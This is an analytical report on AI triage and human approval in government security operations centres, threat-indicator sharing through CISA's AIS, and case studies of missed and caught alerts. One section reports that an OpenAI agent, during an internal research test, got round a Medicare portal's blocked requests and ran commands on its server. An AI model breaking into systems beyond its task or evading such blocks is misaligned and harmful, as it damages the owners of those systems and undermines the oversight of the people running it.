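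The Biden administration issued a separate framework in October 2024 for AI in national security systems. It requires human oversight, trained operators and clear accountability for high-impact uses. It also prohibits some uses, but disabling a suspicious account isn't one of them. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI after taking office in January 2025, so a department needs to confirm which parts of the framework still bind it before relying on them.

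Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum share of the system's mistakes that overseers must catch.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will probably affect few of the tools that sort alerts. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An ordinary ministry's centre may not be exempt, but its triage tool may still not count as high-risk. The Act treats the safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. EU legislators have also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to start in August 2026.

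Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes an addendum on agents to the Australian government's technical standard for AI. The addendum offers agencies best practice, and the standard's existing requirements still apply.

### Eight decisions in order of consequence

The table combines the agencies' advice with the laws. It describes the usual position, and a particular department may have delegated its powers differently.

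| Decision | Who holds the authority | May software act alone? | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | Tier 1 analyst, or the manager who approves a filter | Yes, with testing and monitoring | *Opportunities for AI* |
| Escalating an alert | Tier 1 analyst | Yes, and an agent should do so when uncertain | *Careful adoption* |
| Isolating a machine or disabling an account | The system's owner, or staff the owner has authorised | Only if the action is narrow, preapproved and reversible | *Opportunities for AI*; CISA on authorised staff |
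| Taking a public service offline | Head of the agency, or a delegate | No, because the impact is high | *Careful adoption*; 2014 US security act |
| Notifying a victim | The organisation that holds the data | It may draft updates, but people check them first | UK data protection law; *Opportunities for AI* |
| Ordering other agencies to act | US homeland security secretary, through CISA | The law gives the power to an official | 2014 US security act |
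| Attributing an attack to a state | Ministers or the White House | The agencies' advice doesn't cover it | None of those above |
| Striking back | US defence secretary, when authorised | The law gives the power to an official | US law on military cyber operations |

The weakest safeguards are in the first row. *Opportunities for AI* includes an imagined operations centre that gradually comes to trust its platform to suppress false positives. The scenario doesn't include anyone checking the suppressed alerts. Elsewhere the guide recommends testing tools in realistic conditions and asking vendors for their false negative figures, but it doesn't require a person to approve closing an alert.

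This follows from judging an action by what it changes, since closing an alert changes nothing on the network. A centre could correct for this by also applying the Five Eyes test of impact, likelihood and reversibility to closures. A closure is reversible only if someone has a reason to reopen the alert.

### Approval on paper and in practice

Published rules can't show how carefully people review requests before approving them. An analyst who studies a request for ten minutes may leave the same log entry as one who approves it after two seconds. The experiments on automation bias give some reason to expect quick approvals, especially if the software is usually right.

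The documents also don't show what happens during real attacks. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering US government technology, notes that CISA didn't say how many incidents it had responded to or name the federal agencies affected. CISA also didn't say how long containment took or whether waiting for approval made any of the incidents worse. Its notice is good evidence that these attacks reach government networks, but weak evidence about who should have the authority to stop them. Departments may also have unpublished lists of who can disable what, particularly for classified networks.

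The centre's own records could fill much of this gap. *Careful adoption* recommends prioritising reviews of cases where a person refused an agent's request. Those cases show where the agent goes wrong. To find out whether the approver is paying attention, a manager would also need to look at requests that staff approved without opening the evidence, and at how often they later reversed an action they had approved.

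### Approval, veto and rules set in advance

Under case-by-case approval, software proposes disabling the account and waits for approval. The approver can consider the official's circumstances that night, but the delay depends on how quickly the centre can reach someone with authority, and it grows when several accounts are attacked at once. If one analyst needs 15 minutes for each of 40 accounts, the last decision comes ten hours after the first alert.

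The Five Eyes advice is to get approval before taking high-impact actions. A veto doesn't meet it, because the software goes ahead unless someone objects.

When people set rules in advance, they judge a type of case without seeing the particular one. The software can then act within seconds, and the person who signed the rule can answer for it. But how much judgement people keep depends on the rule's wording. A rule that locks an account if the login comes from a new country on a new device leaves the software little to interpret, while one that locks it if the software considers the login malicious leaves the software the most important part of the decision, even though a person signed both.

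CISA's advice combines elements of these arrangements. The department approves the action in advance, and a designated person decides during the incident whether to take it. This removes the delay of seeking permission, but investigating still takes time.

### The argument over automatic containment

A strong argument for human approval is that people can understand context that AI agents miss. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, write that most current defensive agents learn by trial and error in simulated networks. These agents choose containment actions quickly and well, but they struggle with unfamiliar networks and tasks that require understanding context. This is the judgement of four researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute, based on other people's studies and their own experience, and it applies less clearly to agents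 built on language models. It matches a practical problem in government centres, where an analyst may need a colleague's knowledge or a classified report to explain a strange login.

Accountability is a weaker reason to require human approval than it first appears. *Careful adoption* warns that when several agents share a task, scattered logs can make it hard to tell which one caused an error. With a human approver, investigators know who approved the action, but someone who saw only a one-line summary can't explain much. It may be easier to hold to account the manager who signed a clear rule than the analyst who approved its 200th use that week.

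Automatic account locking seems acceptable because a person can unlock an account in minutes. But software can apply a bad rule to hundreds of accounts before anyone notices, while an analyst would probably become suspicious after the first few. If failed logins from abroad were enough to trigger a lockout, an attacker could also shut out a whole ministry without knowing any passwords. A centre can limit the damage by capping the number of accounts its software may lock in an hour and sending any further cases to a person.

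The main argument for acting automatically is speed. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) describes intrusions that go from first access to data theft within minutes, too fast for a response that relies on people alone. It quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, who says an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour".

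Roth himself instead wants organisations to withdraw services and features they don't need, so that attackers have less to reach. That would help whichever side is right about automatic containment, because it would reduce the number of urgent decisions.

MeriTalk quotes a more specific figure from John Harmon, a vice president at Elastic and a former NSA analyst. Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Harmon concludes that defenders have to automate too, with people overseeing critical decisions. Elastic sells software for this purpose, and individual attacks can be much faster or slower than the average. The figure also doesn't fit the 03:00 case, because the intruder is already using a stolen password when the alert fires. The relevant interval there is the time it takes to copy the official's mail.

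Some alerts are much better triggers for automatic containment than a foreign login. The NCSC recommends planting tripwires, such as fake credentials, where no legitimate user would go. Almost nobody has a harmless reason to use a fake credential, so false positives should be rare. Help Net Security notes that the new attack tools currently favour speed over stealth, which makes them more likely to set off tripwires. A centre that wants to try automatic containment could sensibly begin with these alerts.

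### The 03:00 login under each arrangement

In the example, the alert appears at 03:00 and the analyst opens it at 03:04. If she needs 15 minutes to check it and has the authority to disable the account, the intruder keeps access until 03:19. If she also has to wake and persuade a manager, which might take another half hour, the intruder keeps access until 03:49. A five-minute veto window would expire at 03:05, leaving her one minute to read the alert and object.

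A rule set in advance could lock the account almost at once, but it would sometimes lock out a travelling official. The benefit of acting automatically is only the harm done while a person would still have been deciding. Automatic locking is therefore worthwhile when:

chance of attack × harm per minute × minutes saved > chance the login is harmless × cost of a wrongful lockout

If five minutes of an attacker's access does as much harm as one wrongful lockout, the centre should lock automatically when the chance of an attack is above 5 ÷ (5 + minutes saved). That threshold is 9% if the alternative is waiting 49 minutes for a manager, and 21% if the analyst can act on her own authority after 19 minutes. Giving people authority in advance, as CISA recommends, therefore weakens the case for giving it to software.

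A typical alert in the earlier example's filtered queue has about a 1% chance of being real, far below either threshold. If a second, independent sign of attack were as reliable as the filter, it would raise that chance to nearly 50%, enough to justify locking the account automatically.

The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily and that the analyst always reaches the right verdict. An intruder who copies the whole mailbox in three minutes finishes before she decides, so only software could act in time. An intruder who plans to read the official's mail for months gains little from an extra 19 minutes. A lockout also warns that intruder, and unlocking the account cannot undo the warning.

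The department could approve a milder automatic step, such as ending the session and requiring a second login check. This would delay a travelling official by a minute or two and stop an intruder who had only the password from getting back in. If a needless check did a tenth as much harm as a wrongful lockout, and the step stopped the intruder just as well, the threshold would fall from 21% to about 3%. A sensible rule would apply the step only when the device is new, the country is unfamiliar and the calendar shows no trip. It would exempt accounts that investigators are deliberately watching, without revealing to the night shift which ones they are.

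The analyst would still need to investigate the login and control how the official regains access. *Opportunities for AI* allows automated recovery without human approval unless a change is destructive or irreversible. Restoring an account is neither, but it could let the intruder back in. A centre that lets software lock accounts might therefore still want a person to unlock them, after speaking to the official on a phone number already on file.

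## How threat intelligence moves between agencies and firms

When the 03:00 login raises an alert, someone outside the department may already know that an attacker uses the network address it came from. That makes the address an indicator of compromise, which is a trace of an attack that can be shared. The fingerprint of a malicious file is another example. In the US, software can pass an unclassified indicator from the firm that found it to a federal agency's SIEM without anyone checking its accuracy along the way. Auditors have counted these indicators for years but have learned much less about how many helped anyone catch an attack.

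### From a firm's log to an alert's score

Suppose an engineering firm discovers that an intruder has signed in with an employee's stolen password. The firm's log contains the intruder's network address and the employee's name and email address. The firm decides to share the intruder's network address through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free CISA service that began in 2016.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires a firm to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat before it shares threat intelligence. For example, the firm would remove an employee's details but keep the intruder's address. The choice is harder when an intruder sends malicious mail from someone's hijacked account, because other organisations then need to look for that person's email address.

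Software writes the indicator in STIX, a standard language for describing threats. The record contains what to look for, here a connection from the intruder's address, and the date from which the indicator is valid. An expiry date, a confidence level and a label limiting who may see the record are optional. A companion standard, TAXII, governs how computers exchange the records.

At CISA, software checks each record for personal data and sends anything suspicious to a person, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's audit *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). CISA removes the submitting firm's name and passes the record on in real time. It also attaches an opinion score, which recipients can use to decide which indicators to load into their tools.

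The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which the intelligence community's inspector general compiled from audits of seven departments and agencies, describes two ways agencies handle the indicators they receive. The Energy Department's software downloads indicators and redistributes them automatically. Treasury staff review indicators, import the useful ones into their SIEM and search old logs for matches, which can reveal intrusions that began before the indicator arrived.

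If the same address appears in the 03:00 login on Tuesday, an AI system can raise the alert's score. In the earlier example, a typical alert in the filtered queue had a 1% chance of being real. If the address is 100 times as common in attacks as in harmless logins, a match raises that chance to about 50%.

| Step | Who or what handles it | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to share | The firm's security and legal staff | Fear of lawsuits, regulators or competitors |
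| Removing personal data | The firm, then CISA's software, with a person checking suspicious records | A record waits for review |
| Formatting and sending | Software | A vendor's tool doesn't support the current standards |
| Passing it to others | CISA's software | A handling label |
| Loading it into a SIEM | Software or an analyst, depending on the agency | A low opinion score or too little context |
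| Scoring the alert | An AI system or a fixed rule | The indicator never reached that network |

People therefore have the most control at the two ends of the route. The human check that CISA described to the auditors is for privacy, so it may miss an address that the firm copied incorrectly.

### Labels and classified sources

A firm can mark an indicator, such as a suspicious address, with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colours that show how far recipients may pass information on. Red limits it to the people who receive it, amber to their organisation and its clients, and green to their wider community. Clear sets no limit. A department that received the address marked amber could search its own logs for it but couldn't forward it to another department.

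Classification is a more serious obstacle. The Commerce and Justice departments told auditors that they couldn't use indicators from classified sources to protect unclassified systems because they had no way to transfer them. If an intelligence agency had been first to identify the 03:00 address, a cleared analyst might be able to read about it on a classified terminal, but the SIEM and any AI system scoring the alert on the unclassified network would have no record of it.

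An official can declassify an indicator, but may have to remove any details that would reveal its source. Treasury complained that declassified indicators often arrived without any context. An analyst who knows only that an address is "malicious", and not when it was used or against whom, has little evidence for judging whether a login from it is an attack or the account holder travelling.

CISA has stopped sharing classified indicators because it decided that the results did not justify the technology and staff costs. It shared 2,315 with a small number of infrastructure operators in 2023 and none in 2024. GAO reports that CISA and other bodies had planned to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of indicators held in classified systems.

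Unclassified information can also be withheld or blocked. According to IC OIG, one part of the Defense Department was occasionally denied information that had no label restricting its distribution. A firewall in the department blocked sensitive data after an update to AIS, and staff transferred some restricted but unclassified indicators by hand between May 2023 and January 2024.

### Who joined AIS, and who supplied it

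AIS lost about two-thirds of its participants between 2020 and 2024. The number of indicators collapsed and then recovered, as DHS OIG's figures show:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
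| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The same inspector general had examined the collapse in a September 2024 report. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, volume fell mainly because a key federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS. The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA, which had no strategy for recruiting and keeping them and paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation. One major organisation found out about AIS only through its own research.

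FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* adds that CISA planned an online marketplace to advertise the service but never launched it. CISA also couldn't show auditors in detail what AIS cost in 2021 and 2022.

The pause in outreach can't explain most of the lost participants, because the total had already halved by the end of 2021. The number of participants also had little to do with the number of indicators. AIS lost half its participants but only 18% of its volume in 2021, then a tenth of its participants and 92% of its volume in 2022. FedScoop reports that the collection reserved for federal agencies fell from 9,484,158 indicators to 413,834, which accounts for almost the entire drop in 2022.

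The recovery also depended on one contributor, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March 2024 and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the federal collection.

The 2024 total appears to count many indicators twice. By those percentages, the platform supplied about 4.41 million indicators to each collection, so it was almost certainly putting the same ones in both. The 10.3 million is the sum of the collections, and removing this overlap alone would leave about 5.9 million. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million, a modest improvement on 2023.

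CISA has begun to change its approach since the 2024 report. *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* describes a new set of CISA services that will bring the agency's threat feeds together on one platform. The agency told auditors that the new strategy would include measures of quality as well as recruitment. But in September 2025 its leaders had not yet approved a plan for AIS itself, which costs about $1 million a month to run. CISA said it had no immediate plans to close the service and expected to finish weighing its costs and benefits by June 2026.

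### Why the count doesn't measure usefulness

The number of indicators that CISA makes available is a poor guide even to how many an agency receives. The federal collection grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2024, to 5.3 million. In 2024 the Energy Department received 274,972 indicators, up by half from 2023, and the Justice Department received 123,172, down by a third. The departments may filter or count indicators differently, but neither reported receiving more than about 5% of what CISA made available.

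Agencies also had several complaints about quality:

- **Late:** Treasury's operations centre received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active.
- **Wrong:** the Defense Intelligence Agency couldn't act on information from another agency in May 2023 because it was inaccurate.
- **Unexplained:** the Commerce Department often couldn't tell whether an indicator from AIS was still relevant.
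- **Too many:** the Energy Department described "information-sharing fatigue" among its industry partners.

CISA officials said that recipients had more trouble picking out the indicators relevant to their sector than handling the volume. The complaints are compatible, since a long list is manageable if software can sort it reliably.

A stale indicator can be worse than none. Suppose the intruder abandons the address behind the 03:00 login, and a commercial privacy service popular with travellers starts using it. The address is now as common in harmless logins as in attacks, so a match should leave the chance of an attack at 1%. An AI system that still gives the address the weight it had on Monday would estimate the chance at 50%. This estimate is far above the earlier 9% and 21% thresholds for locking an account automatically, so a travelling official could lose access because of an attack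 on an engineering firm months before.

Duplicates can mislead a system in a similar way. Treasury's centre gets CISA's indicators through AlienVault, a commercial service that combines many feeds, so it could easily receive the same indicator again from another supplier. The second copy adds no new evidence, but if the AI system treats the two copies as independent, it multiplies the odds by 100 twice and puts the chance of an attack at 99%.

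Even a tiny proportion of incorrect indicators can fill an analyst's day. Suppose a department loads all 5.3 million records from the federal collection, and one in 10,000 wrongly points to a service its staff use. If each of these raises one alert a day, analysts will have about 530 false alerts to close. At ten minutes each, that is about 88 hours of work a day, enough to occupy nearly four analyst positions staffed around the clock.

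The auditors barely tested for this. DHS OIG examined 17 unclassified indicators from each year and judged that CISA had shared them in a timely and adequate way. Even if the 17 had been drawn at random, a clean result would be consistent with one indicator in six being faulty, and one part of the report describes the selection as a matter of judgement. The auditors also asked 135 participants for their views. Ten replied, all private organisations, and those interviewed found AIS useful. None of the 25 federal participants they contacted responded.

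DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA made limited progress on the quality of its threat information in 2019 and 2020, while the reported number of participants grew.

A centre could learn more by recording, for each source, how many of its indicators matched anything, how many of those matches were real attacks, and how many hours analysts spent on the rest. It would need to be careful with sources that rarely match, because an indicator of a state attacker's tools may be accurate for years without appearing on a particular network, and still be worth keeping in case it does. Treasury's centre already takes indicators only from sources with a good record.

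Giving every address an expiry date would also help. If attackers also change addresses more often in the AI-driven attacks that CISA warned of in November, a description of their methods will stay useful for longer than a list of their addresses.

### A law on short extensions

The 2015 Act doesn't require firms to share anything. It removes some of the legal risks of doing so. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the main protections:

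- Firms can exchange threat information with competitors without breaking antitrust law.
- They are protected from liability for monitoring their own systems for security purposes.
- Shared information is exempt from freedom of information laws.
- Firms keep legal privilege and trade secret protection for what they share.
- Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

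Justice Department officials told auditors that some companies still feared regulatory or commercial trouble if they cooperated with law enforcement. The Act lets prosecutors use shared information for certain offences, but senior prosecutors couldn't recall a case in which it had served as evidence.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown. Congress restored it on 12 November with an extension that ran out on 30 January 2026. President Trump signed the next extension on 3 February, and it applied retroactively from the original expiry, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). In September, Congress included a further extension in a stopgap funding bill.

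The lapse in autumn 2025 removed the protections but didn't ban sharing, and its effect appears to have been limited, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). CISA officials had expected volumes to fall if the Act expired, but the article gives no figures for how much firms shared during those six weeks. *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that repeated lapses are harmful because they make the rules uncertain. That seems plausible, since a firm's lawyers may tolerate a six-week gap but advise against setting up a permanent automatic feed under a law that could expire again within months.

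According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), industry groups told House leaders in July that another lapse of the Act would endanger Gold Eagle, a newer Treasury clearinghouse through which firms and agencies find and patch vulnerabilities. These groups want the Act renewed, but they said the administration itself had described Gold Eagle as dependent on it.

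At the start of December 2026, the Act was due to expire on 11 December. The House had passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035 and require the government to stay able to share indicators in real time. A Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, had also held up a long renewal because he wanted it to address free speech. After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

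### Channels that depend more on people

AIS mostly moves short records between machines. Several other channels bring analysts from government and industry into direct contact, or share information among a smaller group:

| Channel | Who takes part | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | NSA, defence contractors and their suppliers | NSA analysts exchange intelligence with firms and offer them free protective services |
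| CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | CISA, other agencies and firms | Members plan together and compare notes during major incidents |
| Australia's Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing platform | The Australian Signals Directorate, other public bodies and firms | Members exchange indicators automatically in both directions, using STIX and TAXII |
| UK arrangements under the NCSC | Public bodies and firms | Members have shared reports on an online platform, and industry staff work part-time at the NCSC |
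| EU Cross-Border Cyber Hubs | Groups of at least three member states | National centres pool threat information under the Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since 2025 |

An analyst can ring a colleague at another organisation and ask when the attacker used an address and what happened next. Agencies say AIS often lacks this context. But conversations take time, require enough skilled staff and can't cover millions of indicators. In 2024, participants in a major CISA partnership with industry complained that it was slow to act on tips and had too few technical experts, The Record reported. The article doesn't name the partnership, but the description fits the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative.

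US departments also run their own channels. Treasury launched an automated feed for financial institutions in May 2024, and an Energy Department programme collects indicators from devices at the edges of participating networks. Narrower feeds like these could solve the problem of sorting indicators by sector, but a firm that belongs to several may receive the same indicator from each.

AIS may look worse than other channels partly because the 2015 Act required inspectors general to examine information sharing every two years. A partnership that publishes only its own success stories could have the same problems without reporting them.

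### An email about the Medicare portal

In September 2026, the Australian government learned by email that an AI agent had broken into one of its websites almost 12 weeks earlier. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent made the server behind a Medicare statistics portal run its commands, and read some non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

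Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the US).

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days |
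| From the email to the first time anyone read it | 35.5 hours |
| From then until the Australian Signals Directorate was told | 4 days |
| From then until the portal went offline | 34 minutes |

No published account shows that any government monitoring had detected the breach before the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

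Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent's requests but that the agent had found a way round, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The public evidence doesn't show whether the blocked requests raised no alert or raised one that a filter or an analyst then closed. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, has a 24-hour operations centre, so a lack of overnight staff is unlikely to explain any missed alert.

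Indicator sharing couldn't have warned the agency before August, because OpenAI hadn't yet found the breach. After that, the delay was a matter of judgement. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the hearing that the company had since learned it was better to tell those affected even when it had only partial information.

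Agencies already do a lot of work on wrong or unexplained indicators, which is a reason to wait for certainty. But a warning about a particular server is far easier to check than one address among millions. Services Australia could have preserved its logs and taken the portal offline in response to a warning of a few lines.

The agency's own handling took less than six of the 88 days between the breach and the portal's closure, but that delay would have mattered if an intruder had still been inside. OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, which the security team checked once a day. Staff missed the email on the Thursday it arrived and began triaging it on Friday afternoon. They began validating it on Monday, and the operations centre worked on it that night. The agency rated the impact as low, which may explain the pace, although it made that rating only after confirming the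 vulnerability on Tuesday.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of security incidents involving AI. The US is preparing a broader reporting rule for critical infrastructure. White House officials were reviewing the final version on 1 October 2026, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected start date. Covered organisations would have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

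A rule like this would probably have made no difference to the Medicare case. It applies to an organisation that suffers an incident, and the 72 hours begin only when that organisation believes one has occurred. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate on the day it confirmed the vulnerability, so it would have met the deadline. OpenAI knew weeks earlier, but the rule wouldn't have required it to report because its agent had broken into another organisation's systems.

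To close that gap, Australia would have to require the developer whose agent caused the breach to report it, with the reporting period starting when the developer finds out, and specify whom the developer must tell. Urgent notices could go straight to the agency's operations centre, which is staffed overnight.

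## Incidents in which alerts were caught or missed

In June 2023, analysts at the US State Department investigated a doubtful alert and uncovered an espionage campaign against 22 organisations. Two years earlier, staff at Ireland's health service responded to several warnings about an intruder by scanning and restarting servers, shortly before ransomware disrupted hospitals across the country. In a third case, the FBI's tip line failed to pass on a warning. Inquiries into the three cases show that someone read a warning in each while there was still time to act on it. Software that only brought warnings to people's attention sooner would therefore have solved at most part of the problem.

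The public knows much less about the autumn 2026 breaches at the CIA and the US Treasury, including whether any alert fired.

### A rule written at the State Department

In May 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government began reading email held in Microsoft's cloud service. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign tokens, digital passes that show a user has already logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use it to open government and business mailboxes too, without passwords. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an inquiry by US officials and outside experts.

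The State Department's operations centre noticed unusual access to its mail systems on Thursday 15 June. The next day, a rule called Big Yellow Taxi raised several alerts. The centre's staff had written it, drawing on three years of experience with suspicious mailbox access. The rule used a log of access to items in each mailbox to compare the applications reading the mail with those that normally read it.

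The alerts could have been triggered by normal activity, and the rule had raised false positives before. The centre rated the event as moderate but investigated it and contacted Microsoft the same day. Staff worked through a holiday weekend and established by Monday that intruders had accessed six accounts. They also recognised that the targets were helping to prepare the secretary of state's trip to Beijing, which made it easier to focus the investigation.

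The department later told the FBI that the intruders had been in its mailboxes from 13 June. If that date is right, the centre noticed them within about two days. The group had access to some victims' mailboxes for at least six weeks.

The State Department detected the intrusion but couldn't stop it, because only Microsoft could cancel the key. Microsoft at first assumed that the group had used stolen passwords or compromised devices. The Cyber Safety Review Board dates the cancellation to 24 June, eight days after the department's call, but also says Microsoft discovered the forged tokens only on 26 June. The department counted six more affected accounts between 21 and 24 June, although the inquiry doesn't make clear whether those dates are when the intruders entered the accounts or when staff found them. A thirteenth affected account was found later.

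The Commerce Department could see much less of the same attack. Intruders first accessed its data on 6 June, and it didn't know until Microsoft told it on 23 June. It hadn't bought the premium licence that included the mailbox log, so Microsoft hadn't collected those records and couldn't supply them. British victims had the same problem. Microsoft agreed in July 2023 to provide enhanced logging for free, according to CIO Dive. The log alone wouldn't have been enough, however. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail.

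AI triage could have made the State Department's result worse. A filter like the one at Sophos, which learns from analysts' past decisions, would have ranked the new alerts lower because of the rule's earlier false positives. But a correlation model might have linked several alerts that arrived together about people working on the same trip, if it had access to the travel plans.

The Board's account doesn't include how often the rule had fired, what analysts decided each time or how the June alerts differed from the earlier ones, so researchers can't judge from it which effect would have been stronger. The answer is clearer at Commerce, where AI couldn't have sorted alerts from the mailbox log because the log didn't exist. CISA reproduced the method used to steal the email and concluded that the intruders couldn't have avoided leaving entries in such a log. A rule about foreign logins would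 have been less reliable, since the group sometimes connected from places near its targets.

A State Department official said AI had helped the department reduce noise in its threat intelligence, according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’* (2024). The Board credits the 2023 detection to the enhanced log and the staff who wrote a rule based on it.

### Six weeks of warnings in Ireland

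Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE), had no security operations centre when ransomware struck on 14 May 2021. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE's board, reports that its three security teams had 15 people, two of them students, for more than 70,000 devices. Five of the 15 worked in security operations. By the earlier staffing calculation, that was barely enough to keep one seat filled around the clock, even if they had done nothing else.

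The attackers got in on 18 March, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. Over the next eight weeks, software and people raised several warnings:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, tools common in ransomware attacks, on the first infected computer | The HSE opened no investigation |
| 7 May | The software detected Cobalt Strike on six HSE servers | HSE staff didn't identify the alerts until a supplier raised them five days later |
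| 10 May | A hospital found Cobalt Strike on its own systems | Its security supplier called the risk low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat |
| 12 May | The HSE's security supplier emailed about alerts on two servers | HSE staff ran the scans the supplier requested |
| 12 May, evening | A second hospital reported malicious activity that seemed to come from the HSE | HSE staff investigated the next day and wrongly concluded that the hospital was the source |
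| 13 May | The HSE's supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The security team asked colleagues to restart servers |

The supplier's reassurance on 10 May was wrong, because the antivirus software had failed to quarantine the malicious files at that hospital.

The attackers began encrypting files at about 01:00 on 14 May. The HSE's service desk received the first report from a hospital at 02:50, and staff decided to disconnect the health network during a call that began at 05:10. Doctors and nurses went back to pen and paper. Recovery took more than four months, even though within a week the attackers released a key for unlocking the files.

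Two other bodies acted on similar warnings and escaped most of the damage. One, the hospital that alerted the HSE on 12 May, hired incident responders, reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts and changed its firewall settings. PwC calls it Hospital A, but *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, names it as Beaumont Hospital. The other, the Department of Health, received a warning from its supplier on 13 May and brought in responders, who installed software that blocked the ransomware on most of its systems. PwC concludes that the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had done the same.

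The detection tools therefore raised alerts, and the HSE's supplier also warned it, though late. HSE staff failed to work out what the warnings meant. They didn't connect the hospital's report with the antivirus alerts, and they never called in the incident response firm the HSE already had under contract. PwC attributes this mainly to a lack of expertise and of procedures for handling an attack. Its review relied on documents and selected interviews, and it didn't independently verify everything people told it, but the emails it cites record several of the key decisions.

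AI triage could more plausibly have helped here than at the State Department. On 7 May, five days before the supplier's first email, a language model could have flagged Cobalt Strike on six servers as a probable emergency. A correlation model could have linked the HSE's alerts with those from the two hospitals, but only if all three had sent their data to one place.

But HSE staff might have treated an AI's warning as they treated the supplier's. They might also have been more cautious with software that could disconnect a server a hospital relied on. A simpler change, setting the antivirus software to block malicious activity, might have stopped the tools without AI. The HSE had configured that software only to monitor its servers.

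A fair test of whether a ranking model would have helped would need the HSE's other alerts from those weeks. Some Cobalt Strike detections are harmless because security testers also use the tool, and the published review does not give the number of these false positives or the total number of antivirus alerts. A good model might have made a large difference if staff were receiving thousands of alerts a day, but if they were receiving a few dozen, having someone on duty who understood them would have mattered more.

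### The FBI's tip line before Parkland

The FBI case concerns tips from the public, not network alerts, but the work is similar to tier 1 triage. Staff judge many reports quickly, close most and pass a few to investigators.

Bowdich (2018), then the bureau's second-in-command, testified to the Senate that the tip line had more than 160 staff working around the clock and received about 765,000 calls and 735,000 emails in 2017. That is about 4,100 contacts a day. If 160 people had shared them equally over 220 working days each, each person would have handled about 43 a day, with about 11 minutes for each.

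In September 2017, a man in Mississippi reported a YouTube comment in which someone using the name Nikolas Cruz said he was going to be "a professional school shooter". On 11 October, the agent who received the tip closed it together with a programme manager, according to Inside Edition's *FBI Releases Report Showing How They Ignored Warning Signs About Nikolas Cruz*. Bowdich said the FBI hadn't been able to identify the person behind the comment.

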